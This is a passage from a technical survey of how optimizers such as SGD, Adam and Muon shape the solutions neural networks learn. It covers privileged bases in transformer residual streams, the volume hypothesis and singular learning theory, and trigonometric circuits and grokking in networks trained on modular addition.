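A constant learning rate (α = 0) falls in the last regime for any network with more than two layers. There, the squared slopes shrink faster than v can, because v loses at most a fraction 1 − β2 of its value per step. Eventually v consists almost entirely of squared slopes from earlier in training, and the ratios between the v values of different weights stop changing. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a different learning rate for each weight. The early slopes depend on the starting weights, so the final direction does too. Gronich and Vardi prove that, for deep linear networks, there is no convex measure of weight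 size, other than a constant, that Adam minimizes in all such runs.

They tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 handwritten digits as odd or even. With ε = 0 and training down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰, the largest-entry margin was highest under the fastest-decaying schedule, and small and shrinking under constant and nearly constant learning rates. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights, the margins were similar for most of training. Late in training, the runs with faster-decaying schedules moved towards gradient descent's margin, but the ordering of the schedules remained. Language models never reach such low losses, so these limits are weak evidence about where their training stops.

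### Adam singles out the coordinate axes

Suppose the slopes for one input's weights into two hidden neurons are (3, 1). The sign step is (1, 1). If we first rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the slopes become (1.41, 2.83), and the sign step is again (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0) instead of the original (1, 1). Under gradient descent, the step rotates with the slopes, so rotating first and then rotating back makes no difference to the result. Muon's hidden-layer updates also rotate with the slopes, because rotating a gradient matrix changes its singular directions but not its singular values.

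This dependence on the axes doesn't necessarily produce readable neurons. Suppose the copying network has 100 hidden neurons and tiny random starting weights. While its outputs are near zero, sign descent pushes each neuron's weight from input x1 towards the sign of its weight to the first output, and vice versa. The two weights soon have the same sign, and so do the corresponding weights for x2. All the weights then grow at the same speed until the network fits its data. All 400 end close to 0.1 or −0.1, much as in the spread version, so every neuron mixes both inputs almost equally. With ten inputs, there would be 512 such mixtures, not counting overall sign. Of the four versions, the spread version has the smallest maximum weight, at 0.1, compared with 1 for the identity version.

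Evidence that Adam singles out axes in real models comes from the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. Layers read and write the stream through weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices without changing the function the model computes. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any coordinate to be special.

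Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values on a test batch. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the activations.

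They then tested possible causes:

- The normalization step between layers depends slightly on the axes. Replacing it with a version that doesn't left the outliers in place.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour some axes. Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss.
- The researchers trained another model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and its stream had a kurtosis of about 3. The outliers now appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations.
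- When every read and write had its own random rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, again with no loss of performance.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the strongest remaining candidate among operations that depend on the axes. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model.

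The evidence is mixed on whether Muon produces fewer outliers than Adam. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on text from eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on two.

A single large coordinate can also produce high kurtosis, so high kurtosis doesn't show that the coordinates are readable. Suppose 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and are random mixtures of features, and one more coordinate has the value 20. The kurtosis is then about 74, but the other 1,279 coordinates are no easier to read. The large coordinates may not carry recognizable features either. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with them, but leave a proper test to future work. The rotated models performed just as well, so the network doesn't need this alignment to compute its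 function.

### Muon learns strong and weak directions together

Dragutinović and colleagues studied how Muon affects learning order by analyzing spectral descent in a two-layer linear network. They assume whitened inputs and tiny starting weights whose directions match the target's. In each direction still being learned, the strength of each layer grows at a rate of 1, so the strength of their product is t² until it reaches its target s at time √s. Under gradient descent, the time to learn a direction is proportional to 1/s. The researchers credit the spectral calculation to a paper on imbalanced data by Vasudeva, Deora and co-authors.

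The next table compares the methods on a target with strengths 4 and 1. Gradient descent starts at a strength of 0.001, and spectral descent starts at almost zero.

| Time | Gradient descent: strong, weak | Spectral descent: strong, weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05, 0.003 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71, 0.007 | 1, 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.90, 0.02 | 2.25, 1 |
| 2 | 4.00, 0.05 | 4, 1 |
| 5 | 4.00, 0.96 | 4, 1 |

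Gradient descent spends a long time near a rank-one solution, as it did with M. Spectral descent finishes learning the weak direction at time 1 and the strong one at time 2, without stalling near a saddle. The network it trains has full rank from the beginning, so stopping early doesn't give a lower-rank approximation.

Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, can also fail to learn stronger components before weaker ones. Dragutinović and colleagues note that in a deep linear network with diagonal weight matrices, sign descent follows the same equations as spectral descent.

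They looked for a similar difference in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits. Each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position revealed the digit, so the network could use the shape, the pixel or both. They then tested it on images with no such pixel and images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network relied on the shape alone for much longer than the Muon network did. At the end of training, when the two cues conflicted, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the shape more often after 100 epochs (passes through the data).

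A linear classifier could recover both cues from the last hidden layer of either network. The optimizers therefore changed how much the output depended on each cue, but not whether the network represented it. Finding the digit's shape in the hidden layer would not show that the network mainly used it.

### Shared mechanisms and separate copies

A network can solve related tasks with one shared mechanism or with a separate one for each. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. The network had to map each of the numbers 1 to 4 to a fixed output vector. Each input domain had its own encoder and used its own four perpendicular vectors to represent the numbers, and each output domain had its own decoder. A single 64-by-64 matrix connected all the encoders to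 all the decoders.

Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain. The network could learn a common representation of the four numbers or memorize the combinations separately. SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for combinations it had never seen, and its shared matrix had an effective rank of 4, the minimum for the task. The network trained with spectral descent failed on most new combinations, and its matrix had a much higher effective rank.

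Gradient descent favours the shared solution because a common route receives gradients from every combination that uses it, so it grows faster than a route used by only one combination and fits the data first. Spectral descent removes this advantage by making all the singular values of an update equal. Here the low-rank solution also had the simpler mechanism.

The choice of optimizer can also affect how many attention heads a model uses. Gradient descent learns the heads of a simplified attention model one at a time, but Dragutinović and colleagues prove that spectral descent learns them all at the same time. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task with two directions to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, while Muon activated all 20. Someone looking for a circuit would have many more components to examine in the Muon-trained network.

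The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences around a cycle of eight numbers. A skip of 2, for example, gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on a skip of −2. The SGD model learned the unseen skip almost as well as the skip of 2. Its weights were low-rank, and it relied more on one head than on the other. The Muon model did poorly on the unseen skip and used both heads about equally. The result held for a different unseen skip and for models with three or four heads per layer.

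However, SGD's success depended heavily on the set-up. It failed to generalize when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, added ordinary neuron layers after the attention layers, or reduced the rank of the heads. The first three are standard in language models, so the experiment is weak evidence that SGD would find shared mechanisms in those models. Adam and AdamW failed even in the original set-up.

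Some changes did not help Muon, including stronger weight decay and introducing the skips in stages. But AdamW did better on the unseen skip when the researchers let it update the weights one head at a time, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order of learning matters as well as the solution's final norm.

### When learning everything at once helps

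Learning the strongest pattern first is a disadvantage if that pattern is spurious, meaning it predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for Adam for this reason in *The Rich and the Simple*. Their theory uses data with two informative inputs. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other, so the best boundary between the classes is bent.

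The analysis covers a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the output. Under gradient flow, every neuron turns to point left or right, so the network uses only the horizontal input and its boundary is a straight line. Sign descent steps equally far horizontally and vertically, even though the vertical slope is smaller, so neurons for the two-cluster class point diagonally up or down and the boundary bends. Under certain conditions on the clusters, the bent boundary makes fewer errors on new data.

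Vasudeva and colleagues also compared Adam with SGD on six benchmark datasets that contain spurious cues. One is Waterbirds, in which the background usually, but not always, matches the type of bird. Adam did better on all six, including on measures that focus on examples where the cue fails.

These results seem to conflict with the digit-and-pixel test, in which SGD resisted the spurious cue better than both Adam and Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues resolved the conflict by varying the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger pattern, so SGD learned it first and relied less on the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it learned the shape and the pixel at the same time. The same reversal appeared when only 90 or 95 percent of the training images contained the pixel.

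In the linear example, at time 1.5, gradient descent has learned the strong direction almost completely and the weak one hardly at all, while spectral descent has learned them to strengths of 2.25 and 1. Gradient descent therefore has the better solution if the strong direction is the useful one, but if that direction is spurious, only spectral descent has learned much of what the network needs. Vasudeva and colleagues likewise say they don't claim either optimizer is always better.

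Learning weak directions quickly also helps with rare examples. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) cites speed-ups of up to about two times in language-model training. It also finds that a curvature-related advantage of Muon over Adam grows as the data become more imbalanced. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also favours Muon, but it compares Muon with Adam, not with SGD.

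On a noisy task, the choice of optimizer can also change the function a network learns with almost no effect on its test score. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network to forecast the volatility of US stocks, using SGD, Adam and Muon. They gave each optimizer the same starting weights and the same order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of networks trained with two different optimizers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those of repeated runs with either one. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer. The predictions differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 percent.

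### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues propose that researchers design optimizers to produce particular kinds of solution, even if this slows training. One example is Shampoo, which accounts for how changes to different weights interact. They trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained from the same starting weights with SGD or AdamW, and their hidden activations had a lower effective rank.

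The lower rank is surprising because Tsilivis and colleagues describe Shampoo as similar to spectral descent, which gave a higher rank in the seven-domain task. But the experiments differ in many ways. One measured the activations of a nonlinear network whose training stopped early on each task, and the other a weight matrix in a linear network trained to a perfect fit. Together they don't show whether this family of optimizers generally raises or lowers rank.

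As another example, Pascanu and colleagues suggest making weights sparse by multiplying each weight's slope by a power of the weight's size, which adapts an earlier method called Powerpropagation. If the power is 1, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01 with the same slope. Training then mainly changes weights that are already large, and many others stay close enough to zero to delete. This counteracts the way sign descent spreads weights evenly in the copying network. However, training is slower and needs careful tuning.

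Pascanu and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that changing how the architecture expresses its weights can achieve the same effects. They agree, but point out that someone fine-tuning an existing model can change the optimizer but not the architecture. The second is that networks should learn useful structure from data instead of relying on preferences that people build in. They reply that every training method already has a bias, so researchers may as well choose it deliberately. Switching optimizers for fine-tuning carries a risk, though. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* examines a mismatch that arises when Muon fine-tunes a model trained with Adam, and traces it to the optimizers' different implicit biases.

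## Does simplicity come from the optimizer or from the network itself?

SGD, Adam and Muon tend to find different solutions, but networks trained with any of them often generalize well to new data. One explanation is that the bias toward simple functions comes mainly from the network itself. If random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, any optimizer that fits the training data will probably find a simple function. In one version of this idea, the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well fill far more of the space of weights than solutions that don't.

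### Why random weights favour simple functions

Suppose 100 binary digits specify a network's weights. If a function requires particular values for 10 of the digits and the other 90 have no effect, a random setting of the weights has a 1 in 1,024 chance of computing it. If the function requires particular values for 30 digits, the chance is about 1 in a billion.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general form of this argument to neural networks. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Under certain conditions, the probability that random weights compute a function f satisfies

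P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound doesn't prove that a particular network has a strong bias, so the researchers measured it.

Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and one output of 0 or 1. There are 128 input combinations and therefore 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequent functions all had output lists that a standard compression method could shorten a great deal. A curve fitted to the counts implies that the most frequent function has a probability of about 1 percent, and that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because 10 billion samples are too few to measure probabilities far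 below one in 10 billion.

The strength of the bias toward simple functions depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) traces this bias to components such as ReLU, residual connections and normalization layers. The paper also points out that researchers have settled on designs that work, so the success of those designs doesn't show that every nonlinear network generalizes well.

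In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) drew 4,096 random weight settings for networks of up to 16 layers. The deeper networks tended to have hidden activations of lower effective rank, with or without ReLU. In linear networks, this effect of depth persisted across six ways of fitting the data, including SGD, Adam and picking the best of 100,000 random settings. Huh's claim about hidden activations does not extend to the simplicity of the function.

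### Does training match random sampling?

If we draw weights at random and discard every setting that doesn't fit the training data, the functions that remain keep their relative probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared this procedure with SGD in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. They defined the network's function by its answers on 100 test images, so there are about 10^30 possible functions that fit the training data.

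One experiment compared a million SGD runs with a million functions drawn by random sampling. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random draws. Agreement was similar for Adam and other optimizers, and for other architectures and datasets.

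The agreement is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. The researchers used a formula for the functions of infinitely wide networks instead of drawing actual weights. Both methods also averaged fewer than two errors on the 100 test images. Some images were much harder than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so the match may mostly come from a few images that are difficult for both methods.

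A better test is to change the network's bias and see whether generalization changes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this with ten-layer tanh networks on the task with seven binary inputs. Drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve made complex functions more common. They trained each version from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. With the wider bell curve, errors were much higher when the target function was simple, and SGD usually found functions more complex than the target.

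These results depend on how many functions there are at each level of complexity and how probable each one is. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible functions. With the narrower start, it also roughly halves the probability of each one, so random weights are about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. With the wider start, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but that isn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones.

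However, changing the initial weights also changes how gradient descent behaves, since large starting weights favour lazy training. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the network's bias from the optimizer's. Still, a calculation based only on random weights and the training data predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions that SGD found.

### Guessing weights until they fit

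Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. They repeatedly drew all the weights at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training example correctly. The network, a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, had to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. It was flexible enough to fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

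The guessed networks nevertheless had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD, and wider networks did better. But the training sets contained only 2 to 32 images, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If each guessed network had a 50% chance of classifying each image correctly, fitting 32 images would take about 4 billion guesses.

The result also depends on the method of comparison. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size and compared only networks with similar training losses. When they did not match networks by loss, SGD did much better, because most guessed networks fit the data with a higher loss.

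In later experiments, Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the earlier comparison and found instead that guessing generalized worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the experimental results as seemingly contradictory.

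### Where the optimizer matters

Alexander and colleagues proved that gradient descent can generalize where guessing fails. They studied a problem related to matrix completion, in which a product of weight matrices must recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. With a linear, tanh or sine activation, guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until the guessed solution is no better on unseen measurements than random weights that ignore the data. Gradient descent still generalizes well in these wide networks.

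In a two-layer linear network, each entry of W2W1 is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron. With many neurons and random weights, the entries behave almost like independent random numbers, so fitting the known entries gives almost no information about the missing ones. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing weights at random works better as a linear network gets deeper, until it generalizes perfectly. Huh's finding that random deep networks have lower effective rank is consistent with this result.

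For ReLU networks, the theory is more favourable to the volume hypothesis. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target function, the large network's chance of error on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound still gets worse as the large network grows, but it is lower when a smaller network can compute the target. A ReLU network can switch off neurons it doesn't need, which a linear network can't do.

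SGD doesn't choose uniformly among solutions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if the gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction, SGD's sampling would resemble a random draw that favors weights with a better fit. In the two-weight network with noisy labels, the gradient noise varies greatly along the solution curve, so SGD drifts towards (1, 1).

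The optimizer can also determine whether a network generalizes at all. The linear network with seven input and seven output domains learned a mapping that worked on new combinations when trained with SGD, but mostly failed on them when trained with spectral descent. Mingard and colleagues propose that the network's bias explains why large networks generalize at all, which they treat as a separate question from how to make them generalize better. They say that SGD probably also helps networks learn useful features.

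### Measuring the volume around a solution

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how much of the weight space lies close to a solution. It starts from the share of weight settings whose loss is below a small number ε, and how fast that share shrinks as ε approaches zero.

Suppose the model w1x1 + w2x2 must output zero for every input, and the inputs are independent and of typical size one. Its loss is w1² + w2², which is zero only at (0, 0), and the weight settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. If the two-weight network w2w1x must output zero, its loss is (w1w2)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. These solutions form a cross, and the settings with a loss below ε form a band around it. The table gives the share of the square where both weights are between −1 and 1 that each region covers.

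| Loss below | (w1w2)² | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

A point drawn at random from the square is 42 times as likely to land in the band as in the disc at the first tolerance, and about 10,000 times as likely at the last. The disc's share of the square's area is proportional to ε. The band's share is √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which shrinks roughly like √ε. In general, ignoring logarithmic factors, the share scales as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, equal to 1 for the disc and ½ for the band.

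The local learning coefficient is the value of λ for the region around one solution. Each direction adds ½ to it if the loss rises quadratically, ¼ if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is flat. A solution is degenerate if its coefficient is lower than half the number of weights.

Researchers estimate the coefficient λ by randomly varying the weights around a trained solution. If each setting of the weights occurs with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is its loss and T is a small number, the average loss is about λT above the minimum, so dividing that difference by T gives an estimate of λ.

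Bayesian learning weights each setting by how well it explains the data, and a lower coefficient can make up for a higher loss. With n examples, the region around a solution with average loss L and coefficient λ has a total weight of about e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Suppose one solution has a coefficient lower by 10 than another's but an average loss higher by 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the lower coefficient adds 10 ln(1,000), or about 69, to the log of its weight, and the higher loss subtracts 50, so it has more total weight than the other solution. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 92 and 500, and the more accurate solution has more weight.

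The theory is exact as the number of examples goes to infinity, but *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that real networks may be far from that limit. One problem is that the flat directions must be perfectly flat. For example, adding γ(w1² + w2²) to the loss (w1w2)² raises λ from ½ to 1 however small γ is, even though the band is still visible at tolerances well above γ.

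Deep linear networks have a similar problem. The theory's prediction for a low-rank target requires far more than 1/s² examples, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. If s is 0.01, that means far more than 10,000 examples. In real weight matrices, the singular values shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and negligible ones. The essay still describes estimates of λ as useful and mentions an experiment in which the estimates tracked the length of the algorithm networks had learned.

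### What the volume argument implies for the weights

The volume argument suggests that weights will be hard to read even when the function they compute is simple. In the example with 100 binary digits, many settings compute the simple function because 90 of the digits have no effect, so a typical one of these settings has arbitrary values for those 90 digits.

The copying network with 100 hidden neurons has 400 weights, but its function depends only on the four entries of W2W1. That leaves 396 directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. If we draw all 400 weights at random between −1 and 1, roughly one setting in 3 million gets every entry right to within 0.1. In these accurate networks, the squared weights typically sum to about 133, compared with the minimum of 4 for exact copying, and most of the neurons' contributions cancel. Only about one neuron in ten has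 one incoming weight at least ten times as large as the other.

The local learning coefficient doesn't identify the readable solutions either. It is 2 at every perfect solution of this network, including the one in which two neurons each copy one input and the other 98 are idle. This is because the loss rises quadratically in four directions and is flat in the rest.

### Can the free directions be removed?

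Some of the freedom in the weights is harmless. The two inputs produce activity along only two of the 100 independent directions in the hidden layer, so the output weights on the other 98 can take any value without changing the function. With two outputs, this accounts for 196 of the 396 free directions. Anyone who records the hidden activations can find these weights and set them to zero.

The remaining 200 free directions are the weights of W1, which determine what each hidden neuron carries. Almost any choice of these weights works if W2 undoes it, but the network can't do the computation without them.

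Weight decay restricts both kinds of freedom but leaves 197 free directions, which are the rotations of the hidden layer. Label noise of equal size on both outputs does the same. The random initial weights determine which rotation gradient descent reaches, so its solution is as arbitrary in this respect as a random draw.

ReLU networks can have more of the harmless kind of freedom. Madhow and Wang prove their theorem by placing a small network inside a large one. If the small network has 10 neurons per layer and the large one has 100, the large one has 10,000 weights between two consecutive hidden layers. Of these, 100 stay close to the small network's weights, 900 stay close to zero, and the other 9,000 can take any value in the allowed range. The 90 spare neurons in each layer have strongly negative biases and never switch on, so the 9,000 weights always multiply zero. Deleting the spare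 neurons would recover the small network almost exactly.

The proof requires only enough solutions of this kind to outweigh the bad ones, so it doesn't show that they are typical. In a typical solution, the spare neurons could instead be active and cancel one another, as in the randomly drawn copying network, and deleting inactive neurons wouldn't remove them. Test accuracy, which Chiang and colleagues measured for their guessed networks, can't distinguish the two cases.

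## Do networks trained on modular arithmetic learn one readable algorithm?

The clearest examples of readable mechanisms come from small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers have traced this computation from the input weights to the output and can partly explain why training produces it, but they disagree about whether different networks use the same algorithm.

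### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. A network for this task takes two numbers, a and b, scores every possible answer c, and outputs the one with the highest score.

Sine and cosine waves offer one way to do this. If the numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles by multiplying:

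cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar formula gives the sine. The score for c is then cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer. The frequency k is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. Modulo 7 there are three distinct frequencies, and they give these scores:

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
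| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but the margin can be tiny. Modulo 113, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14. It scores −0.990 on frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

### Reading the algorithm from a transformer

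In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained with AdamW on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs modulo 113. Fourier analysis, which splits a list of numbers into waves, showed that the input weights made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later layers relied on five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

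Two of the four attention heads did some of the multiplication, because a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that also depends on the inputs. Of the 512 ReLU neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. The weights from neurons to scores had almost exactly ten active directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

The researchers then removed the ten directions from the network, which made its loss worse than random guessing. Deleting all the other frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70 percent. Networks trained from four other random starts used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, which differed from run to run. The algorithm also appeared in two-layer transformers and with other primes.

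One common test of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lookup table can pass it. The test filters a network's activity to keep only the part that depends on a + b, then checks whether the answers remain correct. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, point out that this filter averages the activity over all pairs with the same sum. Suppose a lookup table modulo 7 contains 5 + 4 = 2 and gives every answer a score of zero for the other six pairs that add up to 2. Averaging gives all seven pairs a small score for 2, so the table passes. Early in one AdamW run, a network scored 95 percent with this filter and 0.3 percent on new pairs without it. Nanda and colleagues use a similar filter to track progress during training, but their evidence from the weights and single neurons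 doesn't depend on it.

### Grokking and circuit efficiency

The transformer fitted its training pairs early but answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases. The network memorized the training pairs by epoch 1,400. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually until about epoch 9,400, while training and test loss stayed flat. They could see the circuit forming because deleting the five key frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. Test loss fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

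In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why weight decay would favour the generalizing circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. They argue that grokking occurs when a network can learn both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and the memorizing circuit is faster to learn but the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Once both exist, training can reduce the loss, including the weight-decay penalty, by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

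A memorizing circuit must store every additional training pair, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. A generalizing circuit already handles new pairs, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical dataset size the two should be equal. Varma and colleagues tested this account in several ways:

- They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data to generalize. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the dataset grew, and the generalizing ones did not.
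- They took networks that had generalized and continued training them on a small subset of the data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As predicted, that size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.
- They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, just above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at middling test accuracy, one of them at 83 percent. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it.

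These results are strong evidence for the account, because nobody had reported the second and third effects before. But efficiency varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

The account also relies on weight decay, but grokking can happen without it. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which describes speeding up grokking by regularizing a network's representations, cites examples without weight decay and one in which the weight norm was rising. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent's implicit bias has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

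The kind of regularization matters too. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks with no regularization never grokked. Some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did grok, but their input weights were spread over many frequencies. Networks penalized on the sum of their absolute weights didn't grok at any of the three penalty strengths tried. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty favours using few neurons, whereas the trigonometric algorithm uses many. If so, a preference for sparse weights worked against the readable mechanism.

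### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derive the waves from a preference for large margins. With several possible answers, the margin is the smallest amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score on any example, again for weights of a fixed norm. They study networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a weight for each answer c.

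The theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a dataset of all p² pairs. If such a network has the largest possible margin, every neuron uses a single frequency for all three sets of weights, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The first part follows from how a neuron contributes to the margin, averaged over all pairs and wrong answers. Each frequency contributes the product of the neuron's strengths at that frequency in the three sets of weights. A neuron with strength 1 in each set at one frequency contributes 1. If it splits the same squared strength equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35. The total is then 0.71, so the neuron contributes more by concentrating on one frequency.

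The second part depends on the scores of the wrong answers. The highest of these scores limits the margin, so a network with the largest margin gives all wrong answers the same score. In the table for 7, this happens only when all three frequencies contribute equally.

The paper also describes a correct network that is just a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair. For p = 71, it needs 10,082 neurons, compared with 280 for the trigonometric network. Even with the best scaling of its weights, its margin is only about a sixth as large. A table of D pairs has a margin of about 0.385/D, so a table of around 830 pairs would match the trigonometric network's margin. That number is a concrete version of Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, although a cleverer way of memorizing might raise it.

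In the experiments, gradient descent came close to these predictions. Networks with squared activations ended with almost exactly one frequency per neuron. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically made up about 90 percent of a neuron's input power. Both kinds of network used all 35 frequencies about equally.

The theorem describes the best possible network under a very weak penalty, but doesn't prove that training reaches it. It also doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of the 56 frequencies. The norm is unusual too, because it adds up the cubes of the neurons' norms instead of their squares. Dividing a squaring neuron into eight equal parts leaves this norm unchanged but doubles the sum of squared weights, so ordinary weight decay favours fewer neurons here. The theorem doesn't determine which frequencies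 would remain.

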